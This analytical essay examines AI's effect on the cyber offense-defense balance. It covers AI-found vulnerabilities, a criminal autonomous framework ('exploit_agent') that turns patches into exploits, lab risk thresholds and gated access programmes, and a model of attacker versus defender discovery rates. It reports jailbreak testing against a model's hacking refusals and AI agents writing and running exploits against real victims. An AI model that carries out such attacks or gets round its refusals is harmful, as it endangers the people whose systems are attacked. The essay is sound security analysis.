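In 2026, Hacktron AI used an autonomous system to find a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software for remote technical support. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The attackers may not have used AI. Customers who didn't update within four days were worse off because a defender's AI had found the flaw, at least until they updated.

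Wider statistics also suggest that attackers are exploiting more N-days. According to Mascellino's summary of research by Google's threat intelligence group, the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. Attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, which implies that N-days rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google suggests that AI may have helped attackers work out exploits from patches, but the figures can't establish that. Attackers also had twice as many disclosed flaws to choose from, and the number of exploited zero-days jumped to 22 in August.

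VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws discovered with AI, and one of its researchers said that AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But that is higher than the rate for all disclosed vulnerabilities, which is well under half a per cent on Google's figures, although the two organisations may count exploitation differently. VulnCheck's figure also includes only flaws known to have been found with AI. If a criminal finds a flaw with AI and uses it, nobody is likely to record it as an AI discovery.

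In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit targeted a popular open-source system administration tool and got around two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services make after a password. The group planned to use it against many victims at once, but the case isn't an example of a successful attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented its mass use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) gives the criminals' mistakes in using the exploit as another likely reason.

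In September 2026 Google still hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but two months later it had. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on a server that its operator had left exposed. Without human involvement, the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looks for the flaw that the patch removed, writes an exploit and runs it. The closest equivalent in AIxCC was the set of tasks that came with a recent change to the code.

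The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. It isn't clear how much of the data exploit_agent stole, because the server also held ordinary hacking scripts, including some for guessing passwords. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a note in the settings called the project a "pilot". Google believes that attackers may find language models more efficient for N-days than for zero-days, because with an N-day the model has only a limited amount of material to examine.

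Two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software show how little time defenders can have to patch. Attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes the attackers had built their exploits with language models. In one case they gained control of the victim's whole network within minutes. Patching in health care takes an average of 491 days, according to ARPA-H, which is far too slow against attackers this fast.

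Attackers have also adopted AI tools made for penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using one such tool, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in health care, energy, defence and other sectors. Google's analysts saw another, CAIRN, in an intrusion against the American aerospace industry. The analysts found that attackers still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but that the tools sped up their attacks. According to Markovic, defenders also have to deal with large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work as claimed.

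Investigators are more likely to catch careless attackers than careful ones. Google learned of exploit_agent because its operator had left a server open, and says current tools are easy to detect because they favor speed over stealth. Model providers can look for misuse in their records, but exploit_agent also used models on local machines, where no provider could see the requests. A group that used only local models, and used its zero-days sparingly, could stay out of these reports for a long time.

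## How labs, security researchers and AI-risk writers interpret the results

### What the labs conclude

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all present AI as a chance for defenders to pull ahead, but they rely on AIxCC to very different degrees, Anthropic most of all. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published two months after the final, Anthropic said that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point". As evidence, it cited both AIxCC, where teams had used Claude and other models to find planted and real flaws, and misuse of its own models. One criminal had used Claude to run an extortion scheme that would once have needed a team, and a group resembling a Chinese state operation had used it for espionage against telecommunications targets. These misuse cases are stronger evidence about attackers than AIxCC is, because they involved real attackers.

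Anthropic had trained its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find flaws, patch them and test simulated networks for weaknesses, but had avoided training it in advanced exploitation or in writing malware. Six months later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was good at writing exploits even though Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do so. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

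Google's Walker wrote that AI agents could give defenders "an edge like no other tool", and his main example was Google's own Big Sleep. He mentioned AIxCC only as a partnership, because the final's results weren't out yet.

OpenAI was more guarded, saying in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that attack and defence often rely on "the same underlying knowledge and techniques". Its evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, and it didn't cite AIxCC. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on the challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November.

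### OpenAI's risk thresholds

OpenAI uses such tests to decide how dangerous a model is. It rates a model "High" if the model can either develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the next level, "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important real systems, or if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish.

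In that post, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, for reasons it gives in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account administrator rights.

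AIxCC had no part in this decision and could not have settled it, because the competition didn't require any exploits.

OpenAI released the model to the public two days later as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company was relying on safeguards. When testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate wouldn't stop an attacker who kept trying, but OpenAI also has separate systems that look for misuse and can block it.

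### Who may use the strongest models

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve their models' full hacking ability for vetted customers. When Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The announcement mentioned DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge but not AIxCC. According to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now offers the same underlying model to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2 and to the public as Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Security teams apply through a verification programme with three levels of access.

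OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. In August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for approved defenders. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported that Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker safeguards for work such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained further in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue users later.

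Anthropic has also tried giving people the model's output without access to the model. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is much lower if a user can receive a patch but can't give the model instructions. Its Claude Security product therefore scans a customer's own code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer doesn't receive exploits, but a fix still shows where the flaw is.

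### What happens when both sides search everything

These access rules assume that defenders will benefit from searching first. In his 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin explains why they might. Finding flaws has always taken a lot of skilled labour, so attackers and defenders have each examined only a small part of the world's software. They therefore seldom find the same flaws, and attackers keep most of theirs as zero-days. Fuzzing didn't change this much, because it also takes a lot of work to set up. AI can search far more code with far less effort. If defenders use it to find nearly every flaw, attackers will find almost none that defenders don't already know about.

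Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose the world's software contains 1,000 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them, p. Attackers find 1,000 × p flaws. Defenders miss a share 1 − p of those, so the number that only attackers know is

1,000 × p × (1 − p).

If each side finds 5 per cent of the flaws, attackers have about 48 zero-days. At 50 per cent they have 250, and at 90 per cent they have 90. Better searching by both sides therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and hurts them after that. The number doesn't fall back to about 48 until each side finds 95 per cent.

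This assumes that everyone installs every fix. At a 90 per cent discovery rate, attackers know 900 flaws, and defenders have found and fixed 810 of them. If each fix reaches only 60 per cent of systems, the average system is still open to 324 of those 810 flaws. Adding the 90 zero-days brings the total to 414.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know | Attackers' flaws open on the average system |
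|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 49 |
| 50% | 250 | 350 |
| 90% | 90 | 414 |
| 99% | 10 | 402 |

With so many missing updates, finding more flaws barely helps the average system, even at 99 per cent.

The labs' access rules are meant to let defenders search more thoroughly than attackers. If defenders find 900 of 1,000 flaws and attackers find 50, attackers have 5 zero-days, and the average system is open to attack through 23 of the 50 flaws they found. But attackers can also learn about flaws from the fixes, as the criminal system exploit_agent did. If they studied all 900 fixes, the average system would be open to attack through 365 flaws, nearly all of them N-days. Chauvin expects a rough transition in 2026 and 2027 for this reason. Many industrial and household devices rarely get updates, and some can't receive them. He expects the problem to shrink as developers scan new code and fix flaws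 before release, because users then have no update to install.

However, the two sides may not search independently. Chauvin thinks that attackers and defenders who run the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. If both found exactly the same 90 per cent, attackers would have no zero-days, although the average system would still have 360 flaws because of missing updates. Attackers can also try to avoid overlap, and they already concentrate on code that nobody fuzzes, which they can identify from OSS-Fuzz's public reports. If each side found half of the flaws and attackers avoided the defenders' half completely, they would have 500 zero-days instead of 250. If each side found 90 per cent, this tactic would hardly help, because defenders would miss only 100 flaws.

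It is unclear how close defenders are to 90 per cent. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He reasons that most severe flaws are easy to spot once somebody reads the right code, and that nobody had looked for flaws in most of these programs before. Firefox allows a rough check. Mozilla found over 270 flaws in it with Mythos's help, and GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more. If those 81 were the only ones left, the first search would have found about 77 per cent. The true share is probably lower, since a better model would presumably find others.

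*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses Rice's theorem to argue that a complete list of vulnerabilities may be impossible. The theorem implies that no general method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. Defenders therefore have no guarantee of finding every vulnerability, but Chauvin's argument requires only that they find a very large share.

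Chauvin is much less hopeful about what happens after attackers have a flaw. In 2025 about 4,000 new vulnerabilities received a "critical" rating, while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. He thinks this gap exists mostly because attackers lack the time to exploit more, in which case AI-written exploits would close it. But attackers may have exploited so few because they already had all the flaws they needed, in which case the gap would close more slowly.

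Cheap AI labour would also change whom criminals attack. A small clinic may be easy to break into but not worth a week of a skilled criminal's time. If an AI agent can do the work for a few dollars, the clinic becomes worth attacking. Chauvin thinks this could multiply the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people by ten or more, and that the problem could last long after zero-days become scarce.

### Why attackers may gain first

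Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, also expect attackers to gain more in the short term. They think defenders could have the advantage later, but they are less confident of this than Chauvin and say it will take a coordinated effort. They reviewed how each side was using AI and found that defenders used it widely to detect threats but not to sort and repair vulnerabilities. Attackers were already using it on a large scale to deceive people, through phishing and fake audio or video. Most AI attacks on software had happened only in research, so much of the early advantage they describe has little to do with finding bugs.

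Guo and colleagues cite AIxCC as a sign of AI's promise for defence. They also list flaws in SQLite among "real-world attacks" that used language models, citing the same source they use for AIxCC's repairs. Defenders found those flaws, so their discovery isn't evidence of what attackers were doing.

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) contains a more serious misreading. The three security specialists warn that AI could tip the balance "completely in favor of cyber attackers". As evidence, they say the AIxCC teams found "54 new vulnerabilities in a target system" in four hours of computing. The organisers had planted those 54 flaws in many different projects, and the systems ran for about six days. They also cite Big Sleep's discoveries, which were real.

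Adkins and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the AIxCC figure, because they also describe criminals using AI to break into networks and steal data. They add that AI can help average hackers work faster or attack more targets even if it doesn't outdo the best hackers. But they also wrote that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass" elite human hackers. In the same month, Anthropic said that many of its new model's skills did not yet match those of security professionals, although it had an incentive to praise the model. The claim by Adkins and colleagues was premature, though the models of 2026 have come much closer to fitting it.

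Adam Shostack points out in *Vulnerability Finding* that attackers can tolerate false alarms better than developers can. An attacker who gets a hundred suspected flaws from a model can try to exploit each one and ignore the failures, while a developer has to investigate all hundred, even though most may be wrong. This advantage shrinks as models become more accurate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview's main improvements in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save defenders time.

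Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine existing arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considers how AI might change each. Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike and when, while defenders have more bureaucracy and have to keep their systems working as they protect them. But defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it, and an attacker has to get past every layer of protection.

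AIxCC is relevant to only a few of these arguments. An attacker needs only one opening, and automated repair could reduce the number available. But automated repair does nothing about bureaucracy, and the competition had no network for defenders to monitor. Lohn also notes that people measure the balance between attackers and defenders in different ways, including money spent, damage done and the temptation to attack. Defenders could remove thousands of flaws and still suffer more damage if attackers made better use of the rest.

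### The dispute over releasing the systems

Kathleen Fisher, the director of the office that ran the competition, explains in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that the finalists had to publish their systems to receive their prize money. The objection is that publication gave attackers free tools, and someone could adapt the designs to write exploits. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers could use the proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) for real flaws before users have the fixes, and that their own comparison of the systems' methods could help people build hacking tools.

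The organisers addressed the danger from PoVs by withholding them while maintainers worked on fixes. Because the systems also repair flaws, Zhang and colleagues compare them to OSS-Fuzz, which helps defenders fix flaws before attackers can use them. Carlini and colleagues similarly compare language models to fuzzers. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did. Fuzzing still became a standard defence, and they expect the same to happen eventually with language models.

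The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds the crash, and the attacker still has to write the exploit. A system built on a language model can be extended to write the exploit too, and an attacker can switch off the part that writes patches.

The cost of running these systems offers only a little protection against misuse. Zhang and colleagues say the systems are hard for small teams to adopt because they ran on large cloud set-ups with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task. That would hinder amateur attackers as much as volunteer maintainers. But Trail of Bits has released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. Michael Brown, who led the team, says in DARPA's podcast that "literally anybody can use it". He sees this as a way to help defenders, who have to protect everything all the time while an attacker needs to be right only once.

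The case for releasing the systems has become stronger since 2025, because they now add less to what attackers can get elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues found thousands of serious flaws with Mythos Preview using a simple set-up and roughly one paragraph of instructions. An attacker with access to a comparable model would gain little from a complicated system built for the weaker models of 2025. Maintainers have gained something from the release, but it took more than downloading a program. DARPA set aside an extra $1.4 million to reward the teams for using their systems on critical software.

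### From finding bugs to helping attackers

All these interpretations must connect a machine's ability to find flaws with an attacker's ability to do more harm. Anthropic's tests suggest that the gap between the two is large. The company regularly runs its models on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-level scale. Level one is a basic crash, which could have earned points in AIxCC, and level five is complete control over what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels but reached level three only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and reached level five in ten fully updated programs.

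Mythos Preview scored a little more than twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the measure closest to AIxCC's, but on the measure that matters most to an attacker it scored ten and Opus 4.6 scored zero. A contest that counts crashes could therefore have missed most of the increase in danger between the two models. It could also have overstated the danger of Opus 4.6, which found many flaws but could rarely exploit them.

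Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from public evidence. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations reported 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free model use for such searches. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them. AIxCC avoided part of this problem by giving every team the same budget.

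Whether a model's ability to write exploits gives a user uplift depends on what that user could already do. The most direct evidence about less skilled users comes from Anthropic, where engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw that would let them run commands on another machine. They left it working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who says that Mythos needs less detailed instructions than earlier models and finds more, which lowers the barrier for beginners.

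These accounts suggest substantial uplift, at least in writing exploits. But Anthropic's engineers aren't typical beginners, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how the engineers would have done with older tools. The engineers also had a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public, and they didn't have to break into anyone's network.
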